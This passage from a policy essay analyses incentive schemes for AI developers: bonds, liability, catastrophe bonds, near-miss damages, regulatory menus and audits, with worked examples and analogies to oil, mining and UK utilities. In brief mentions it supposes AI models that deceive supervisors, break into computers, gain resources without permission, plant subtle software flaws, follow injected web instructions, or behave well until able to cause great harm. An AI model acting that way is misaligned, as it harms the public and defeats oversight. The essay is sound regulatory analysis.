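In the third test, someone who guessed would succeed once in 1,024 attempts, so the government should limit the number of entries. A test for "a model that does not deceive its supervisors" or "an adequate safety plan" would be much harder to write. A prize for either would go to whoever best satisfied the judges, so false passes would again be a problem.

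### Executives' own pay

A reward to the company may not reach the people who decide how carefully it works. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years has little personal interest in a payment the company will receive in three.

After hackers broke into Microsoft's systems, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus. A board committee scores each executive's cybersecurity work.

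The amounts at stake can be small. Suppose an executive earns $20 million a year, including a $2 million bonus, a quarter of which depends on individual performance. A third of that quarter is $167,000, less than 1 percent of total pay. If most of the rest of the pay is in shares, a product launch that raises the share price by 2 percent could easily be worth more.

The choice of measure also matters, because a board that scored AI executives on how few incidents their teams reported could repeat BP's mistake of relying on injury rates at Texas City.

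British bank supervisors offer a better model. They tell each bank which problems are urgent, and when the bank sets the responsible manager's bonus, it must consider whether that manager dealt with them. An AI regulator could do the same with audit findings, making one named executive responsible for each serious fault. The developer would hold back part of that executive's shares until a later audit confirmed that the fault was fixed, even if the executive had left.

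## Requiring a bond that is lost if safety fails

Banks found it hard to recover bonuses they had already paid, and a government could have the same trouble with an AI developer. A bond avoids this problem because the developer hands over money in advance and gets it back only if a stated failure doesn't occur.

### How a bond works

A government might require a developer to deposit $500 million with an independent trustee before releasing a model. The law would list the failures that would cause the developer to lose the money, such as the model breaking into another company's computers or giving someone essential help with a deadly attack. A tribunal independent of both the developer and the regulator would decide whether such a failure had occurred. If it had, the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the trustee would return it to the developer after five years, or later if many people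 were still using the model.

A developer that can't spare the cash could pay a bank or insurer to guarantee the bond. After a failure, the guarantor would pay and then try to recover the money from the developer. If the guarantor had no right to recover it, a careless developer would have little to lose, unless the guarantor inspected its safety work and set the fee accordingly.

In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested using bonds to stop police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. An officer would deposit money on joining, receive interest on it while employed and get it back on retirement, but would forfeit it for misconduct.

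*Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (Perrings, 1989) extended the idea to new technologies whose dangers nobody can estimate from experience. The regulator would base the bond on the average expected damage for the familiar parts of a project, and on the worst outcome that people find believable, whatever its probability, for the unprecedented parts. Perrings noted that the Chernobyl disaster made a meltdown at similar plants much easier to believe, even though it may not have changed the probability of one.

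The regulator would adjust the size of the bond as evidence came in, which would give companies a reason to study their own risks. If holding a bond costs 5 percent a year, a study that persuades the regulator to cut the bond by $200 million saves the company $10 million a year. Perrings expected company-funded research to understate the harm, but the interest on the bond would pay for public research that could check the companies' findings.

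In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings (1990) proposed that a company get its bond back only if it proved that the suspected damage hadn't occurred and wouldn't occur. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the company. An AI developer probably couldn't meet that burden, because nobody can prove that a model will never do harm. An AI bond therefore needs an end date.

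Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, used research on employment to explore three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Moral hazard can affect the party holding the bond as well as the one posting it. A regulator that kept forfeited bonds would profit from finding failures, so giving the money to victims is safer. Because of liquidity constraints, even a careful company may be unable to raise the deposit. The law may also cap the amount a company can forfeit, or require proof that the company was at fault.

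### How large the bond must be

Suppose the $40 million safety programme cuts the chance of a forfeiting failure over five years from 10 percent to 2 percent. As with a reward, the bond (B) multiplied by the change in risk must at least cover the cost of the work:

0.08B ≥ $40 million, so B ≥ $500 million.

If tying up the money costs the developer 5 percent a year, net of any interest the deposit earns, holding the bond for five years costs $125 million.

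| Developer's average cost | Does the work | Skips the work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety programme | $40 million | $0 |
| Holding the bond | $125 million | $125 million |
| Forfeiting the bond | $10 million | $50 million |
| Total | $175 million | $175 million |

At $500 million the totals are equal, and a slightly larger bond makes doing the work cheaper than skipping it. The holding cost is the same either way, so it doesn't affect whether a developer is careful, but it may affect whether it develops a model at all.

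A government could create the same incentive by paying $500 million to each developer that went five years without a failure, at an expected cost of $490 million per careful developer. A compulsory bond would cost the government nothing, and if the bond were voluntary, the government could pay each developer $175 million to cover its costs.

A careful developer still has a 2 percent chance of losing $500 million through bad luck. The tribunal could return the money to a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution, but it would then have to judge the developer's hidden effort, and the bond was supposed to avoid the need for that.

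### Smaller developers

Holding the bond costs $25 million a year, which is 0.25 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 25 percent for one that takes in $100 million. The smaller company would probably also pay a higher rate for a guarantee. At 12 percent a year, its holding cost would be $60 million.

A smaller bond is enough if the safety work is cheaper. If a small developer could achieve the same reduction in risk for $4 million, it would need a bond of only $50 million. But if its model is dangerous enough to need the full $40 million programme, a smaller bond would give it too little reason to do the work. An exemption for small companies would also encourage large ones to release risky models through small subsidiaries.

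In some industries, the companies that can't get a bond are the ones the public would most like to see leave. In March 2002, Texas began requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond, a form of private insurance against environmental damage that the producer can't pay for. Insurers based their prices partly on each producer's safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

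Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month assigned by the state, so he could compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of others still waiting. The table uses figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*:

| | Before | After |
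|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells abandoned by departing producers each month | about 16 | about 3 |

Violations of the state's rules fell by about 23 percent. Output fell by about 5 percent among the smaller four-fifths of producers, but most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The wave of departures was also brief, with only 8.4 percent of the smallest producers leaving the following year.

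The comparison only looks at abandoned wells before and after the change, so other factors may have contributed to the fall in their number, though the fall was sharp and came when the theory predicts. It is less clear that AI would follow the same pattern. The Texas producers with the worst records tended to leave, but there is no comparable evidence that small AI developers are more careless than large ones. If they aren't, a bond that drove them out would reduce competition without making the remaining models safer.

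### When the bond is too small or isn't there

On federal land, the minimum bond for oil and gas companies was $10,000 per lease. The government had set its minimums in the 1950s and 1960s and never adjusted them for inflation, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025). Plugging a single well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 (NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*), and a lease can have many wells.

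The US Government Accountability Office warned in 2019 that bonds were insufficient. Public Citizen, a campaign group, calculated that bonds under the old rules would cover about 6.5 percent of the cost of cleaning up the wells, even at a low estimate of $35,000 each. A company could therefore walk away from a well, forfeiting about $2,300 to avoid a $35,000 cleanup. The 2026 edition of *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* cites a count of at least 15,913 abandoned wells on federal and tribal land at the end of 2021, with many more undocumented.

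State bonds have the same weakness. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, they were smaller than the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Ho recommended varying the bond with features that affect the cost, such as a well's depth and distance from groundwater. An AI regulator could similarly set larger bonds for models with more dangerous capabilities, and should review the amounts every year.

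Companies can also pass the liability to someone with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little revenue were especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. Wells that changed hands produced similar amounts afterwards but were less likely to be plugged eventually. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* describes wells passing through a series of ever-smaller owners until the last one goes bankrupt. An AI developer could similarly sell an ageing model to a company with few assets. To prevent this, the regulator could keep the seller's bond until the buyer has posted one of the same size.

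The weakest guarantee is a company's own promise. American law allowed financially strong coal companies to guarantee the clean-up of their own mines without a deposit or an outside guarantor. Three of the largest producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. A self-guarantee depends on the company's finances, so it loses its value when the public needs it. Leading AI developers might look just as strong when a regulator first assesses them.

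Some mines stay half-abandoned for years despite a legal duty to clean them up. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition* reports dozens of these "zombie" mines in Kentucky.

### Harm greater than the company can pay for

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Creditors and legal costs can make the problem worse by using up what the company has left. A bankruptcy lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026) said that environmental costs can't be paid once the money is gone.

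Suppose a developer worth $2 billion could cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and the $40 million programme would cut the chance of it from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent. The programme saves the public $100 million on average, so it is worth doing. But the developer can lose only $2 billion, so the programme saves it just $2 million on average.

A bond would have to be at least $40 billion ($40 million ÷ 0.001) to change this, which is 20 times what the developer is worth. A smaller bond is still useful because it stops the company from paying the money to shareholders before victims can claim it. But a bond can't make the company lose more than it has, and nobody could collect it if a disaster killed everyone.

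One alternative is to charge developers for the risk in advance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure all AI developers against such disasters and charge each a fee based on its risk. In the example, the fee would be $200 million without the programme and $100 million with it, so the developer would do the work. Experts, including some from the developers, would estimate the risks. To encourage honesty, a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay them more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. But this scoring method can't help if the experts don't know whether a developer's safety work has reduced the risk.

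Another proposal, published by Lawfare, would make the other frontier developers pay whatever damages the company that caused the harm couldn't. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. This would give developers a reason to press careless rivals to improve. However, those measures reflect a company's size more than how careful it is, so safety work wouldn't reduce its share much.

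### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sometimes pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them for taking the risk. If a disaster of a kind specified in advance occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Regulators could require developers to have this cover before licensing them.

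Because investors lose the deposit, the developer's incentive has to come from the price of cover. The proposal would charge each developer a base rate plus a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. That index could have the same problems as ESG ratings. The proposal puts the annual cost of cover at 10 to 14 percent of the fund. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the fund would hold $350 million to $500 million.

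At that size, the price can't do much to encourage safety. The $40 million programme costs $8 million a year over five years, so covering it would mean cutting a careful developer's annual payment from $10 million to $2 million. The authors think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the upper end, each of the five would then pay roughly $100 million a year, and an $8 million discount would be easy to offer.

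Developers also need a reason to buy protection. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argued that insurance probably won't work without legal liability, because a company has little reason to insure against harm that others would pay for. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence, and stop them from passing the cost to others by contract.

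### Damages for near misses

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. The company would still exist after a near miss, so a court could make it pay for the larger risk it had taken.

In the $100 billion example, suppose one near miss in 20 turns into the full disaster, and the safety programme cuts the chance of a near miss from 4 percent to 2 percent. Charging $5 billion for each near miss would make the programme worth $100 million to a developer that could pay, which equals its value to the public. The developer worth $2 billion can't pay that much, but the threat of losing everything after a near miss would be just enough to justify the programme, because cutting that risk by 2 percentage points would save it $40 million on average. A $2 billion bond tied to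 near misses would therefore give the developer the same incentive as a $40 billion bond tied to the disaster.

This works only if near misses usually come before disasters. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might cause none.

### Proving that a failure happened

Developers will often dispute that their model caused the harm. A hacker might use three companies' models along with his own skills, and each company could blame the others. Strict liability doesn't settle such disputes, because the victim still has to show which model contributed. If only half of all failures led to forfeiture, the bond in the first example would have to double to $1 billion, and holding it would cost $250 million.

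The AI Frontiers proposal discusses several ways to decide when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, is faster, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a disaster. The proposal suggests freezing the money when such an event occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. An industry-wide trigger based on total losses would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but would also weaken each company's reason to be careful.

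Some failures are hard to detect. A thief may copy model weights without setting off an alarm, or a model may put a subtle flaw into software that nobody discovers for years. To stop developers from protecting their bonds by monitoring less, the regulator could require certain logs and have an outside company store them.

A large bond also gives developers a motive to hide incidents. As with incident reports, the regulator can charge less for a near miss that a developer reports than for one it hides. But if the developer worth $2 billion has only a 20 percent chance of being caught, hiding a near miss costs it $400 million on average, so it would hide near misses if the charge for reporting one were higher than that. At $400 million per near miss, the safety programme would save the developer only $8 million, which isn't enough for it to run the programme. A developer worth $20 billion has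 more to lose by hiding, so the charge for a reported near miss could be as high as $4 billion, and the programme would save it $80 million.

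## Offering a choice of terms that reveals safety effort

A single bond or reward suits some developers better than others, because the same safety work costs them different amounts. A government that doesn't know these costs could offer developers a menu of terms to choose from. If the menu is designed well, each developer's choice reveals information about its costs. Economists call this screening. No government seems to have tried it with AI developers, so the evidence comes from theory and from menus offered to British energy and water companies.

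### Why the low-cost developer earns more

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that sets a company's price and subsidy without knowing its costs. For a menu of terms to work, each kind of company must do at least as well with the terms meant for it as with any others. A low-cost company can pretend that its costs are high, so the regulator has to pay it enough that it gains nothing by pretending.

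Suppose a safety programme costs one developer $40 million and another $150 million, and auditors can confirm whether a developer has run it. The government must offer each developer $150 million to get both to run the programme, which leaves the low-cost developer a profit of $110 million.

The government could also offer $75 million for a half-size programme, which costs each developer half as much. The low-cost developer would make $55 million on those terms, so the government would have to pay it $95 million to run the full programme instead. If the full programme is worth $300 million to the public and the half-size one $210 million, the options compare as follows:

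| Offer | Public benefit | Payments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million for the full programme | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $95 million for the full programme or $75 million for half | $510 million | $170 million | $340 million |
| $40 million for the full programme | $300 million | $40 million | $260 million |

The menu is the best of the three, although it leaves useful work undone. The second half of the high-cost developer's programme would be worth $90 million and cost $75 million, but paying for it would add $55 million to the low-cost developer's profit.

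In Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), the regulator can see what a company spent but not whether low spending came from hard work or a natural advantage. A low-cost company chooses something close to a fixed price and keeps most of what it saves, while a high-cost company chooses terms that reimburse more of its spending, so it has less reason to economise.

### A menu with a penalty for failure

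If auditors can't see whether a developer did the work, the terms can depend on whether its model later fails. Suppose the programme cuts the chance of a failure from 40 percent to 5 percent. Terms A pay $100 million but impose a penalty F after a failure, and terms B pay $20 million with no penalty. The developers' average gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| Choice | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer |
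|---|---|---|
| A, and do the work | 60 − 0.05F | −50 − 0.05F |
| A, and skip the work | 100 − 0.4F | 100 − 0.4F |
| B, and skip the work | 20 | 20 |

The low-cost developer prefers A to B as long as F is below $800 million, and it does the work if F is above about $114 million. The high-cost developer would never do the work on these terms. It prefers B to taking A without doing the work if F is above $200 million. With any penalty between $200 million and $800 million, therefore, the low-cost developer takes A and does the work, while the high-cost developer takes B and skips it.

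Without inspecting either developer, the regulator then knows which one skipped the work. But the public still has a model that is eight times as likely to fail. If that risk is unacceptable, the regulator has to require the work or restrict the model.

Now suppose that neither developer can pay more than $150 million, whatever penalty the terms state. The low-cost developer still takes A and does the work, for an average gain of $52.5 million. The high-cost developer can now take A, skip the work and gain $40 million on average, twice what it would get from B. The government then pays it $100 million for work it did not do and mistakes it for a careful developer.

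Cutting the payment under A to $75 million would fix this menu. The high-cost developer would gain only $15 million from A, while the low-cost one would still gain $27.5 million by doing the work. But the judgment-proof problem returns if developers can't pay at least $114 million. Even the low-cost developer would then rather risk the penalty than do the work, so no pair of payments will help.

### British energy and water companies

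Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate energy and water, decide in advance how much regional monopolies may recover from their customers. A company that spends less than its allowance keeps part of the saving, so it has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Both regulators used menus to discourage such exaggeration.

Under Ofgem's information quality incentive, a company whose forecast was close to Ofgem's own estimate received a better upfront payment and a larger share of any savings. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) sets out the rewards for transmission companies. If Ofgem's estimate was £100 million, they were:

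| Actual spending | Forecast of £100 million | Forecast of £110 million | Forecast of £120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £2.50 million | £2.38 million | £2.00 million |
| £110 million | −£2.50 million | −£2.38 million | −£2.50 million |
| £120 million | −£7.50 million | −£7.13 million | −£7.00 million |

In each row, the company does best if its forecast matches its spending, as the theory requires. But a company that exaggerated by £20 million would lose only £0.5 million, and might hope that its forecast would push up Ofgem's estimate.

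Companies consistently forecast more than they spent. Some of the difference may have come from real savings, but Ofgem decided in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) to drop the scheme for gas networks and electricity transmission. It explained that the incentive works only if the regulator's estimate is independent of the company's, and that in these industries it wasn't. It also called the scheme complex and often misunderstood. Some companies replied that the scheme might have worked better if Ofgem had published the details before they submitted their plans.

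Ofgem's replacement lets companies keep a larger share of their savings where Ofgem can estimate costs independently. Ofgem's working assumption was a share of 50 percent for those costs and 15 percent for the rest, so a company with 60 percent of its costs in the first group would keep 36 percent of any savings. In Ofgem's latest decisions, the share is 39 percent for gas transmission and 50 percent for gas distribution, according to the consultancy Oxera (2025). Companies also pay a 10 percent penalty on costs that Ofgem removes from their plans as poorly justified.

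Ofwat introduced menus for capital spending in 2009 and extended them to operating spending in 2014. Anglian Water's *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015) argued for abolishing them. Anglian, as a regulated company, had an interest in the outcome, but it backed its argument with figures.

In 2014, companies made their final choices after Ofwat had published its own estimates, so the choices couldn't help Ofwat set those estimates. Companies left 20 of the 26 choices unchanged. Ofwat recorded that Northumbrian Water, one of the exceptions, lowered its choice for water from 98.3 to 94.0 percent of Ofwat's estimate. Companies again had little to gain from choosing accurately. For every £100 million in Ofwat's estimate, a company that spent £90 million earned £5.10 million if it had chosen £90 million in advance and £5.00 million if it had chosen £100 million.

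Anglian also surveyed the industry, and 12 of the 18 companies replied. None rated the importance of its menu choice above 3 out of 5. Ten gave a 4 or 5 to the incentive to earn a good grade, or avoid a bad one, when Ofwat assessed their business plans. Reputation seems to have mattered more than the menu, and a public grade might have a similar effect on AI developers.

For its 2019 review, Ofwat switched to cost-sharing rates that depended on a company's plan. A company that asked for 10 percent more than Ofwat's estimate would keep 40 percent of any savings and bear 60 percent of any overspending. One that asked for 10 percent less would keep 60 percent and bear 50 percent. Ofwat's *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020) rejected the claim that these rates led companies to ask for too little.

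An AI regulator could avoid the British menus' weak incentives by making it expensive for developers to choose the wrong terms. In the menu for the two developers, a penalty of $267 million would cost each developer about $27 million if it chose the other's terms. Ofgem's other problem would be harder to solve, because an AI regulator would probably get much of its information about costs and risks from the developers.

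### The ratchet effect

A company may hide its low costs if it expects the regulator to use them against it later. This is an example of the ratchet effect, in which good performance leads to tougher terms next time. Soviet factory managers held back output because planners raised the target of any factory that exceeded its target. Ofgem recognised that a company might also leave an expected fall in costs out of its plan, then keep part of the saving when it spent less.

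Suppose the government offers the menu for two years, with a penalty of $267 million. The low-cost developer gains $47 million a year from A and $20 million from B. If it takes A in the first year, the government learns that its costs are low and cuts the second year's payment until the developer makes no profit. The developer could instead take B in the first year and A in the second, for a total of $67 million. It therefore skips a year of safety work to protect its future payments.

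If the government promised to keep the menu unchanged, the developer would take A both times and gain $93 million. Ofgem made a similar promise by fixing its sharing rates throughout a five-year price control. AI changes so quickly that a five-year menu could become badly outdated before it expired. A promise covering one or two generations of models might be more practical.

Safety standards can have the same effect. If a developer's model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and the regulator then makes 99 percent the minimum, other developers will be less keen to show how well they can do.

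### Moving developers between light and strict inspection

A regulator can also use a developer's record to decide how closely to watch it. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, Harrington (1988) tried to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections and fines were rare. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of companies lightly and another strictly. It moves companies it catches breaking the rules to the strict group, and they can return by complying.

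Suppose safety work costs a developer $8 million a year, and the law limits fines to $20 million. The regulator inspects 10 percent of the light group each year and 30 percent of the strict group. A developer caught skipping the work in the light group moves to the strict group without paying a fine. In the strict group, a developer caught skipping the work pays the fine, and one found to have done it returns to the light group.

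The average fine in the strict group is $6 million a year, less than the work costs, but doing the work can also get a developer out of the group. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a developer that starts in the strict group and never does the work expects to pay about $46 million over the long run. If it does the work only while it is in the strict group, it expects to pay about $28 million.

The developer therefore spends about a quarter of its time in the strict group and does the work during that time. The regulator inspects it in 15 percent of years on average. If the regulator instead inspected everyone at that rate, the average fine would be $3 million a year and nobody would do the work.

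Doing the work a quarter of the time may be acceptable for pollution that builds up slowly, but not when a single lapse could let an AI model cause serious harm. But AI developers might respond more strongly than polluters to the threat of strict inspection, because it could delay their launches. If the delays cost the developer more than about $36 million a year, it would do the work even in the light group to avoid being moved to the strict one.

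### Developers who think their systems are safer

Developers may also disagree with the regulator about how dangerous their systems are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its system might do to outsiders. The regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

The government could make the developer pay for all the harm after it happens, which would work if everyone agreed about the risk but fails when the developer is too optimistic. Suppose a release would earn the developer $500 million. The regulator estimates a 10 percent chance of $10 billion in harm, or $1 billion on average. The developer estimates a 2 percent chance, so it expects to pay only $200 million and releases the system.

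The government could charge for the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. In the model, this can prevent harmful systems from going on general sale, because the government can tax away all the revenue from them. It works less well at the earlier testing stage, when the developer decides how many people should try the system. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable release, so it wants a larger test than the regulator does. Suppose the chance of learning about the risks grows with the square root of the number of testers. A developer that puts the ratio of benefits to costs at twice the regulator's figure would then want a test four times as large.

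To correct this, the tax would have to vary with the developer's optimism. But if the regulator asked developers about their beliefs, they would pretend to be pessimistic so they could pay less. A single tax rate would be right on average but wrong for most developers.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a rule with two stages. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator approves the system for release. Otherwise it limits the system to a test with a set number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and in the model the rule gives the best possible outcome even with limited liability. A reward could achieve the same outcome if the government paid it only to developers that chose the right size of test, and made it large enough to persuade even the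 most optimistic developers.

The rule works less well in an earlier version of the model, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where the developer also decides how innovative to make its system. Testing and approval then prevent some harmful releases but don't ensure that the developer chooses the best level of innovation. Both versions assume that withdrawing a system stops the harm, but withdrawal can't stop it if the developer has published the model weights or someone has stolen them. A small test may also miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a system.

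### What a voluntary audit reveals

A developer that chooses to be audited may reveal something about its safety before the results arrive. Suppose three developers look the same to outsiders. If everyone knew how careful each was, their safety work would add $90 million, $60 million and $30 million to their market values. Without audits, outsiders value each developer's safety work at the average, $60 million.

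The most careful developer can gain $30 million by proving its quality through an audit. Once it does, outsiders credit the other two with an average of $45 million, so the middle developer gains $15 million by having an audit too. Only the least careful developer stays silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it is the least careful. Economists call this process unravelling, and it suggests that governments may not need to make audits compulsory.

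Inferring low safety effort from a developer's silence depends on several conditions that may not hold for AI. If an audit costs $20 million, the middle developer won't have one, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the least careful. Outsiders also have to notice the silence, and they may blame it on trade secrets or a shortage of auditors. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information.

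Choosing an audit also reveals little if careless developers expect to benefit from one. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and passing it is worth $30 million. A careful developer passes 90 percent of the time and gains $22 million on average, while a careless one passes 60 percent of the time and gains $13 million, so both choose the audit. California's SB 813 may encourage careless developers to seek audits, because a developer does not necessarily have to pass an audit to use it in court.

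The government could make the choice more revealing by requiring a bond. If failing the audit meant losing a $40 million bond, a careful developer would still gain $18 million on average, but a careless one would expect to lose $3 million and so would not take part. Developers would have to register before the audit and agree to have the result published. Otherwise, a careless developer could get a secret audit first.

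### Too few developers, and too much confidence

A menu can work even with a single company. In Baron and Myerson's model, the range of costs describes the regulator's uncertainty about one monopolist. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, too few for the regulator to estimate the usual range of costs, and it might learn more by examining each one's accounts than by offering a menu. But the regulator doesn't need to know the costs exactly. With a penalty of $267 million, any developer that could run the programme for less than about $67 million would take terms A and do the work, and the others would take B.

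The menu is much more sensitive to the chance of failure. If skipping the work led to failure 20 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, the high-cost developer would gain $47 million on average by taking A and skipping the work. The low-cost developer would also gain nothing by doing the work. With so few developers and failures, the regulator might not discover its mistake for years.

A menu reveals what developers believe about their safety, and developers could make the same mistake about themselves. Suppose the true chance of failure without the work is 40 percent, but both developers believe it is 10 percent. Both will take A and skip the work. The penalty would have to be at least $800 million to make the high-cost developer choose B, and at that level the low-cost developer would have no reason to prefer A.

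The regulator could reduce this risk by having outside testers estimate the chance of failure and show each developer the results before it chooses its terms. This should help with common failures, such as a model following malicious instructions hidden in a web page, because testers can measure how often they happen. For failures too rare or unfamiliar to estimate, the regulator would do better to require the safety work directly or limit the model's release.
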